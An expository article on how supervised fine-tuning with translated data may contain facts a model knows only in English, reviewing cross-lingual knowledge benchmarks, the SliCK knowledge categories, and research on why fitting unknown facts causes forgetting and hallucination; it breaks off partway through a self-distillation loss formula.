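# Fine-tuning on facts a model knows in one language but not in another, and its effect on hallucination

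## How a model can know a fact in English and not in another language

Large language models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Most do better in English, because English makes up so much of the text they learn from. Developers who want a model to work well in Swahili or Tamil commonly translate English training examples into those languages. Some of the translated examples contain facts that the model can state in English but not in Swahili or Tamil. Researchers have not settled whether training on such examples makes a model more prone to hallucination, meaning false answers stated as fact.

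A model gets nearly all its factual knowledge from pretraining, which runs a huge body of text through a neural network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After enough sentences about Mongolia, the network assigns a high probability to "Ulaanbaatar" as the continuation of "The capital of Mongolia is". The result, called the base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow requests.

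Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer pairs questions or instructions with target answers and trains the base model further on the pairs. For a question $x$ whose target answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum is smaller when the model already gives the target answer a higher probability. SFT is mainly meant to teach the model how to respond, but many target answers contain facts, and SFT trains the model to state those facts whether or not it learned them in pretraining.

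Researchers test what a model has stored with closed-book question answering, in which the model has no search engine or documents and must answer from its weights. The result depends on the language of the question, because pretraining ties a fact to the words in which it appeared, and a question in another language consists of different tokens. The model can answer only if pretraining also supplied the fact in that language, or if the network connects the two languages internally. This connection is unreliable. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that a model could seldom retrieve in Persian what it had learned in English once the experimenters had removed Persian text about the relevant entities from the training data.

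*ECLeKTic*, a Google Research post by Goldman and Shaham (2025), gives the example of the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from eastern Java that has an article only on the Indonesian Wikipedia. A model can give the inscription's date, 1269, when asked in Indonesian, but has less knowledge of it in Chinese or German.

### The ECLeKTic benchmark

The post introduced ECLeKTic, a benchmark for measuring how much knowledge crosses from one language to another. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (*ECLeKTic*, 2025) built it from the July 2023 contents of Wikipedia in twelve languages, seven written in the Latin alphabet (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Indonesian) and five in other scripts (Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew). For each language they sampled 100 articles with no counterpart in the other eleven, leaving out very short articles and those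 with fewer than 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and an answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions of general knowledge and added the context a foreign reader would need, so that "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". After translation and another round of human checks, 384 questions remained, each in all twelve languages, for a total of 4,608.

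The source language is the language of the original article, and a target language is one into which the team translated the question. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in the source language and 39 of those 60 correctly in a target language as well, its "overall success" is 39% and its "transfer score" is 65% (39 out of 60). Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models in the paper, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. Olmo 2 7B, a small open model, scored 1.6% and 17.2%. Goldman and Shaham report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 52.6% and 77.0% by April 2025.

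More recent scores come from Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, who put each question to twenty models ten times in each language. They report plain accuracy in the target languages, which also counts answers that were wrong in the source language, so their figures are not comparable with overall success. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Correct in source language (%) | Correct in target languages (%) | Cross-lingual gap (points) | Transfer score |
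|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.5 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 45.8 |

The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from source to target language, and the source column here is the sum of the two columns after it. A model can have a small gap and still transfer poorly. Gemma 3 4B loses only 1.9 points because it gets so few answers right even in the source language, and it still fails in the target language on more than half of those. The averages also hide differences in both directions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures imply that about 15 answers in 100 are right only in the source language and about 7 in 100 are right only in the target language. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that answers a question correctly three times out of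 ten in both languages will sometimes appear to know the fact in only one of them.

Bajpai and colleagues also distrust the transfer score, because it rises when a model's confidence in its facts increases in the source language, even if the relation between the languages stays the same. They instead fit a line $t = ms$, where $s$ and $t$ are the shares of correct attempts at a question in the source and target languages, and use the slope $m$ as the measure. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66.0 to 78.0, but the slope (on a scale where 100 is perfect) rose only from 81.7 to 84.6. Across all twenty models, the slope averages 79.1 for languages that share a script and 61.7 for those that do not. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a benchmark in five languages, also found that transfer depends strongly on linguistic distance and often differs between the two directions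 of a language pair.

ECLeKTic assumes that if Wikipedia has no article on a subject in a given language, a model's training data contains little text about it in that language. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models. Only 39 of the 384 questions come from English articles, so ECLeKTic mostly tests knowledge from other languages. Its twelve languages do not include Swahili or Tamil.

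A wrong answer in the target language does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Its overall success was 34.5% with the question alone, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when the prompt also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. With the source-language passage in the prompt, overall success was 94.3%, so the model had little trouble transferring a fact across languages when it was given the fact. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) got better answers without supplying any information. They told models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language and reason in it. This raised accuracy in ECLeKTic's target languages by about 15 points, compared with 6 for reasoning in the language of the question.

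### Four states of a fact

A model may know a fact in both of two languages, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. An invented example is the English question "In what year did the Ras Mbuni lighthouse open?" and its Swahili version, "Mnara wa taa wa Ras Mbuni ulifunguliwa mwaka gani?", where the right answer is 1884. To test which case applies, a researcher asks the model each version many times and looks at the years it gives.

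If the model answers 1884 in both languages, it knows the fact in both. English shipping histories and Swahili newspapers may both have mentioned the date, or the model may have learned it in one language and transferred it to the other.

If a model correctly answers 1884 in English but answers 1902, 1871 and 1910 in Swahili, and never 1884, the fact is English-only. The Swahili answers are hallucinations, even though they are fluent and specific.

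A model can also know a fact in another language but not in English. For example, it could know about a lighthouse in Swahili but not in English if only the local Swahili press had written about it. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that a model correctly gave Saudi Arabia as the country of Rashed Al Shashai when asked in Arabic, but failed when asked in English and in Swahili.

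If 1884 never comes back in either language, the fact is known in neither.

Now suppose that a developer turns the question and its answer into a fine-tuning example. What the example contains, from the model's side, depends on the state of the fact:

| State of the fact | English example | Swahili example |
|---|---|---|
| Known in both | familiar | familiar |
| English-only | familiar | new |
| Known in Swahili only | new | familiar |
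| Known in neither | new | new |

Here, a model "knows" a fact in a language if it produces the fact when asked in that language, regardless of what its weights contain. A model asked in Swahili gets a fact wrong whether it knows the fact only in English or in neither language, so its Swahili answers don't distinguish the two cases. But if it knows the fact in English, the fact is stored somewhere in its weights.

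### Training data by translation

English-only facts get into training sets because developers often make multilingual tuning data by translating English examples. Writing examples from scratch in a low-resource language, one with little text in the model's training data, is slow and expensive and often requires native speakers. Researchers have therefore frequently used machine translation, as *LuxInstruct* (2025) notes in presenting a Luxembourgish dataset that avoids it. Much of the translated material comes from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 English instructions with answers written by a language model. According to *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), the Okapi project translated Alpaca into 26 languages, and MITS translated a version of it into 132. Researchers still translate English data. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) describes generating some 200,000 English examples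 and translating them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, translated an English set of software commands into eleven languages.

Translating a fine-tuning example into another language does not ensure that the model knows the fact in that language. A developer might keep only English examples whose facts the model already states in English, including the one about the lighthouse. After the set is translated into Swahili, the target answer to the lighthouse question is still 1884, but the model would have answered 1902. English sets also favour subjects that English speakers write about, and Swahili text probably contains little about many of them. Examples that do not depend on a stored fact, such as a request to shorten a paragraph, do not have this problem.

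Translation can also break the task that a training example is meant to teach. A machine translator may correct the grammar mistake that the model was supposed to fix, or translate two rhyming words into two that do not rhyme. Sant and colleagues fine-tuned four models in 50 European languages and measured their accuracy on an instruction-following test. Compared with the models before this training, directly translated data lowered accuracy by 29.8%, while data adapted to keep each task intact raised it by 12.9%. Studies of unfamiliar facts that use translated examples have to keep these translation errors out of their comparisons.

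*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning on examples written by native speakers with fine-tuning on the same number of examples translated from English. It tested eight base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Models trained on native data generally did better on tests originally written in the language being tested. On CMMLU, a Chinese test that includes questions on Chinese culture, Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.3 after training on native data and 68.4 or 67.6 after training on translated data, depending on the translator. There was no consistent difference on a mathematics test and a multiple-choice knowledge test, both translated from English.

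To test whether translation errors or missing local knowledge explained the gap between native and translated data, Chen and colleagues translated the native examples into English and back. This introduced translation errors in both directions but kept the native subject matter. The round-trip data beat data translated from English in all ten Chinese comparisons and in six of ten Russian ones. They concluded that missing language-specific knowledge probably does more harm than translation defects, which the Chinese results support better than the Russian ones. But native data also had a large advantage on XQuAD, a test in which the prompt includes the passage containing the answer, so a shortage of stored facts cannot be the whole explanation. On CMMLU, the gap for Qwen1.5-7B almost disappeared when the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a hundredth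 of its previous value. They did not check which facts the base models already knew in each language, so it remains unclear whether facts known only in English contributed to the result.

### What training on English-only facts might do

Fine-tuning a model in English on facts it does not know makes it give wrong answers to other questions it used to answer correctly. If Swahili training data includes a fact the model knows only in English, that fact is like an unknown one because the model never gives the answer when asked in Swahili, but the answer is already in the model's weights.

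The model might therefore learn to guess. Training pushes it to produce a year it could not recall from the Swahili question, and it may go on to answer other Swahili questions with years it cannot recall either. Training might also damage stored facts, if changing the weights so that the model answers 1884 in Swahili disturbs other dates in either language. Alternatively, training might make stored facts easier to reach. If the model starts to use what it learned in English to answer the Swahili question, it could also start to recall other English-only facts in Swahili, and it would then hallucinate less in Swahili.

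These effects could occur together and partly cancel out, so researchers could not distinguish them from a single accuracy figure after training. To test for them directly, researchers would sort the training examples by whether the model knows each fact in each language, fine-tune on each group separately, and then count false answers to questions not used in training. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of this test, beginning with work in English alone.

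## The English experiment that linked unknown facts to hallucination

Researchers had often conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining would teach it to hallucinate, because it would be trained to give answers it had no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted training examples by what the model already knew and varied the proportion of each kind. They used one base model, a version of Google's PaLM 2 (2023), and worked only in English.

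Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built to test search systems and described in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). It draws on Wikidata, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. Hand-written templates turn each fact into a question. For example, the template for the place-of-birth relation gives "Where was Arve Furset born?" Sciavolino and colleagues chose 24 relations, leaving out those with very few possible answers, such as gender, and used only facts that matched a sentence in Wikipedia.

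This material suits the experiment because the facts are largely independent. Learning where one person was born does not help a model predict where another was born, so a change in accuracy on test questions is unlikely to come from the new facts themselves. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on twelve of the relations and kept seven others for a separate test. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the target exactly. Because the fine-tuned model answered every question, they treated a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination.

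### Sorting questions with SliCK

The sorting method is called SliCK, short for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge". A base model does not reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt begins with four other questions and their answers, which show the model what to do. Because the choice of examples can affect the result, SliCK uses ten prompts, each with a different random set of four.

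For each prompt, the researchers collected one greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. They also collected 16 sampled answers, in which chance plays a part and less probable tokens sometimes appear. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. If $g$ is the share of greedy answers that are correct and $s$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, the four categories are:

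| Category | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $g = 1$ | every greedy answer is correct |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < g < 1$ | some greedy answers are correct, but not all |
| WeaklyKnown | $g = 0$ and $s > 0$ | no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is |
| Unknown | $g = 0$ and $s = 0$ | none of the 170 answers is correct |

A question that the model gets right with seven of the ten prompts is MaybeKnown. One correct answer among the 160 samples is enough to make a question WeaklyKnown, so that category probably includes some lucky guesses. The paper groups the first three categories as Known.

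A fact labelled Unknown can still be in the weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that for 9% of their questions, a model's internal signals ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Still, the label predicted later behaviour well. After fine-tuning on any single category of facts, PaLM 2 answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

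The label also depends on the prompt's language. SliCK could label the opening date of the invented Ras Mbuni lighthouse HighlyKnown in English and Unknown in Swahili. Gekhman and colleagues had no reason to draw this distinction, because all their prompts, training examples and test questions were in English.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different proportions of Known and Unknown examples. They trained the model on each set for many epochs (passes through the data). They tracked how many examples of each kind the model had fitted, meaning that it gave the target answer, and how well it did on test questions.

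The model fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. When its accuracy on a separate development set peaked, it had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Developers often stop training at this peak, a practice called early stopping. When training continued to convergence, the model fitted nearly the whole training set, including the Unknown examples, and its test accuracy fell.

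A larger share of Unknown examples in a set of fixed size also means fewer Known examples, which could by itself lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each mixture with the Unknown examples removed. With early stopping, models trained on the full and filtered sets were almost equally accurate, so the Unknown examples had almost no effect. At convergence, models trained on the filtered sets were more accurate. The damage therefore came from fitting the Unknown examples, and a developer could avoid most of it by either stopping early or removing them.

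They also trained the model on sets drawn from a single category, and on a "natural" set with the same mixture of categories as the source data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all test questions and on those that were HighlyKnown before fine-tuning:

| Training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, convergence |
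|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Overall accuracy is low even in the best case because about a third of the test questions were Unknown, and the model almost never got those right. The HighlyKnown columns measure the damage more clearly because they cover held-out facts that the base model had produced with all ten prompts. A model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of these questions correctly at early stopping, but by convergence it answered 55.8% correctly and gave false answers to the rest.

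Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall result, 43.6%. Training on HighlyKnown facts worked slightly better for HighlyKnown test questions, but the model then scored 60.1% on MaybeKnown questions at early stopping, against 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts. Training only on what a model knows best therefore seems to give it too little practice with facts it recalls less reliably.

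The WeaklyKnown row matters for the multilingual question because it covers facts that the model had produced at least once before training. Fitting them still cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%, so a fact's appearance in the model's earlier output was not enough to make it safe to train on.

As a third remedy, Gekhman and colleagues briefly tried changing the target answers for Unknown questions to "I don't know". With a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. The model trained on the changed answers attempted 58.7% of test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence, and 61.8% of its attempts were correct at both points. However, it answered fewer questions correctly overall than the ordinary model, about 36% of all test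 questions at early stopping.

### The regression

To put a number on the harm, the researchers compared models from different mixtures and different stages of training. They fitted a linear regression that predicts test accuracy from the training examples a model has fitted:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_U}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_K$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted. Accuracy is in percentage points. Unknown examples are harmless early in training, before the model has fitted them, and the formula reflects this by leaving them out of $N_U$ until then. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy among the models.

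Take a training set that is half Known and half Unknown. Suppose the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. The predicted accuracy is

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0 \approx 40.6.$$

Once it has fitted the Unknown half as well, the prediction is

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4.$$

The predicted loss of about 4.2 points agrees with the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% that Gekhman and colleagues measured for such a set, although both measured figures are 2.4 points higher than the predicted ones. The formula is less accurate at the extremes. For a set of only Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% at full fit, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%. It also treats all Known examples alike, so it predicts 44.2% for both the HighlyKnown and the MaybeKnown sets, which reached 40.0% and 43.2% at convergence. The formula is more useful for estimating differences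 between mixtures than for predicting the accuracy of a particular model.

### What the formula would imply for a translated training set

Suppose a developer has 100 English examples with the same mix of known and unknown facts as the source data. The paper gives the Unknown share as 36% in a footnote, while its table of counts implies 33.9%. At 36%, the model knows 64 of the facts in English and does not know the other 36. The developer then translates all 100 examples into Swahili. If, for illustration, the model knows 24 of the 64 facts only in English and knows none of the other 36 in Swahili, the Unknown share rises to 60%.

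If the English coefficients applied to Swahili training and Swahili test questions, predicted accuracy after the model had fitted every example would change as follows:

| | Known share | Unknown share | Calculation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English set | 0.64 | 0.36 | 36.9 + 4.7 − 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Swahili translation | 0.40 | 0.60 | 36.9 + 2.9 − 5.0 | 34.8 |

The loss of a little under four points comes entirely from the 24 English-only facts, which count as Known in the first row and Unknown in the second. If fitting them in Swahili did no more harm than fitting ordinary Known facts, the prediction would stay at 38.6%. Nobody has measured any of the Swahili quantities in this example, including the 60%.

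Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how far the Unknown share can differ between languages in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five models about each fact in Arabic and in English. They adapted SliCK, sampling eight answers per question and labeling a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter were correct. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, 75.2% of the facts were unknown in Arabic and 67.2% in English, so at least 8% must have been unknown in Arabic but not in English. In the English formula, moving 8% of a fully fitted training set from Known to Unknown lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points.

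That 8% is a lower limit, since facts that the model knew only in Arabic would partly offset those it knew only in English. It also comes from subjects on which Arabic text should be relatively plentiful, so the gap might be wider for English examples about American television or British towns. Aijaz and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models on these facts, so their results help estimate how many examples would change category in translation, but not how much harm those examples would do.

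Their work also shows how easily a researcher can mislabel facts when comparing languages. The original target answers were in Arabic. In a pilot with 200 facts, only 6 counted as known in English, and the number rose to 30 when the researchers accepted other names and spellings. A Swahili version of SliCK would have the same problem. If the target answer is "Uholanzi", the Swahili name for the Netherlands, and the model replies "Netherlands", exact matching counts the answer as wrong. With enough such replies, a fact the model knows would be labelled Unknown.

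### Why the English coefficients may not carry over

The coefficients changed even within English. On test questions from the seven relations that were not in the training data, the weight for fitted Known examples fell from 7.3 to 3.2, and the weight for fitted Unknown examples shrank from −8.3 to −3.0. With these weights, fitting the Unknown half of a half-and-half set would lower accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 4.2. All these figures describe one model giving short answers, and could change with a different model, answer format or set of relations.

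Baseline accuracy would also differ in another language. Fine-tuning can lower accuracy only on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. If a model knows half as many of the test facts in Swahili as in English, and fine-tuning makes it lose the same fraction of them, accuracy falls by half as many percentage points. The coefficient for Unknown examples would then be closer to zero in Swahili, even though each known fact was just as likely to be lost. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on held-out known facts in each language, as in the HighlyKnown columns above.

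The formula also uses only the overall share of Unknown examples, while later work in English suggests that their distribution matters. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a small model the details of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about people it knew, but in one version they replaced all the birth-year examples with ones about people it did not know. In that version, accuracy on the birth years of other known people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on death years was 61.8%, compared with 65.0%.

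Even a small number of unknown examples did severe damage when they were the only examples of their type. Keeping some known examples of the same type in the training set reduced the harm considerably. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in EntityQuestions.

Translation could easily produce this kind of clustering. A model might know the founders of many American companies in English but almost none in Swahili, so nearly every translated example about company founders would be Unknown. Suppose 60% of the examples in that training set are Unknown, and a second set has the same share spread evenly across its subjects. The regression predicts the same accuracy for both, but Dang and colleagues' evidence suggests that the first would probably do more harm, at least on questions about company founders.

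The biggest uncertainty is whether facts the model knows only in English would behave like the Unknown facts in the 2024 experiment. Most of those were probably facts that PaLM 2 had never learned well enough to use. An English-only fact would also be labelled Unknown in Swahili, but its answer is already in the weights. If Swahili training makes that answer easier to reach, the model could fit the example faster than an ordinary Unknown one. Early stopping would then keep the model from learning fewer of these facts, though there might also be less reason to exclude them. The WeaklyKnown results are evidence against assuming that English-only facts are harmless, since the model could also partly reach WeaklyKnown facts and fitting them still did harm. Whether English-only facts would do the same depends on why new facts disturb old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated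 this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, after reproducing the English effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

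## Why learning new facts damages old ones, and what that predicts for other languages

Kaplan and colleagues ran their main experiment on the smallest of their three models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts that it knew firmly in English and 8,000 that it did not know. All the facts came from four EntityQuestions relations, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. They then tested the model on held-out known facts from the same relations. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

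Within two epochs, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as it fitted the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had fitted nearly all of them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy held steady and ended at 95.8%. The two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them. Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown questions, which test facts the models had known less reliably. It dropped by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 points in the larger ones.

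The damage also occurs in still larger models. When Dang and colleagues repeated their test with one wholly unknown type of fact on Qwen 2.5 32B, the model lost an average of 74% of its accuracy on known facts of that type.

### Three explanations

One possible cause is that the model learns from its training examples to answer every question, even if it has to guess. If so, all unknown facts should do about the same harm, whatever their subject.

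Another possible explanation is that the network has limited capacity for facts, so new ones may displace old ones. If so, the damage should be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts.

The third is interference. A network represents similar things with similar patterns of numbers, so an adjustment that stores a fact about one town may also change the network's answers about towns with similar representations. If so, the damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

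To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen the countries of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by about 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, even with a million places.

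The model had to store the same number of facts in both cases, so limited capacity does not explain this difference. Both kinds of place also required the model to give answers it could not have learned beforehand, so a general habit of guessing does not explain it either.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind:

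| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The kind of answer made little difference. With a million places, name-like strings caused a drop of 38 to 41 points and random identifiers a drop of about 4, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

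These results favour interference, but they do not rule out a narrower form of copied behaviour. Random identifiers are easy to recognise, so the model could learn to guess only when it sees one and treat real towns as before. Name-like strings lack this cue. Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the model's representations of real places moved during training. With random identifiers, the change levelled off at about 5%, which they attribute to learning the question format. With name-like strings, it reached about 11%. This makes interference more likely, because a new habit of guessing would not obviously require the representations of real places to move.

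Copied behaviour does occur, though. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, added up to 3,000 unknown facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The model learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly. It had declined to answer 3,189 test questions, about 15% of the total, before this training, but declined none after training on ten unknown facts.

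This change did not require unknown facts. After training on a single unknown fact, the model still declined 758 questions, but when the researchers added ten known facts, it declined none. The model probably stopped declining because every training example contained an answer. This increases hallucination on questions the model could never answer, and Kaplan and colleagues' measure leaves those questions out.

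Some of these small training sets also made the model repeat answers. After training on ten unknown facts alone, it gave less than half as many different answers as before. In the runs where this happened, 9,393 of its roughly 210,000 answers were "Alençon".

After Pletenev and colleagues trained the model on 500 unknown and 500 known facts, it could no longer answer 802 of 2,732 questions that it had previously always got right. About 81% of those losses involved the same broad kinds of subject or answer as the training facts. That looks like interference, but 500 facts cover many kinds of subject, and the paper does not give the share of all test questions that involved those kinds, so the losses may be less concentrated than they appear.

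### The forgetting law

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, a list of $d$ numbers that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer $y$ has its own list of numbers, $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that links the keys to the answers. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

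Now suppose that the model trains on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. One step changes the memory by approximately

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. For an old subject $x_h$, this step changes the score of answer $y$ by

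$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so $\rho_{jh}$ measures the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan. If the score of "Greece" rises above that of "Italy", the model no longer gives the correct country for Milan.

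For $M$ new facts, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate law for $P_h$, the probability that the model forgets the old fact about $x_h$:

$$P_h \approx g(r_h), \qquad r_h = \frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \rho_{1h}^2 + \rho_{2h}^2 + \dots + \rho_{Mh}^2.$$

Here $m_h$ is the right answer's margin over the next most likely answer before fine-tuning, and $g$ is a function that falls as $r_h$ rises. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a wider margin for the old fact or more dimensions in the keys. The larger losses on MaybeKnown facts fit the law, since those facts probably had narrower margins.

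The law is only a rough guide because its derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning and that each new fact has a different answer, although thousands of invented places shared the same few countries. The researchers use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it can fail even at that. If the similarities in the table above are used as overlaps, $S_h$ is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers ($0.45^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000$) and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but they caused a loss of no more than 4 points, against 10.3 for the names. Either these similarities are a poor measure of the overlap that matters, or the law is incomplete.

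### Preventing the damage

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store many facts. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the main experiment while letting training change only one part. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly at the end:

| Weights that training could change | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
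|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Updating only the attention weights taught the model the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and the model forgot little of what it already knew. In tests that updated smaller groups of weights, the model tended to forget more when it learned more new facts. Attention-only training seems to limit forgetting because it prevents the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that updating all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, but the results in their tables contradict this.

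Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also traced the damage to the feed-forward part. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The model lost much of what it knew about the original people within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. A tiny network with no attention behaved much the same way. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

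This drop came before the model had learned much about the new people, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment accuracy fell as the model fitted the new facts. Early stopping might therefore protect a model less when its training data contains only new subjects.

Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention did change. After their models were trained on unknown facts, attention to the person's name in a question fell, and this drop went along with the drop in accuracy. Penalizing changes to the attention outputs reduced the damage to facts of the affected type. The two findings may be compatible, because attention depends on the output of the feed-forward parts of earlier layers. Training could change the feed-forward weights, which would shift attention away from the name. Zucchet and colleagues also used a much smaller model, which completed biographies instead of answering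 questions.

Developers who want a model to learn new facts need a different remedy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which the model trains while staying close to an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

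$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_j^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_j\right).$$

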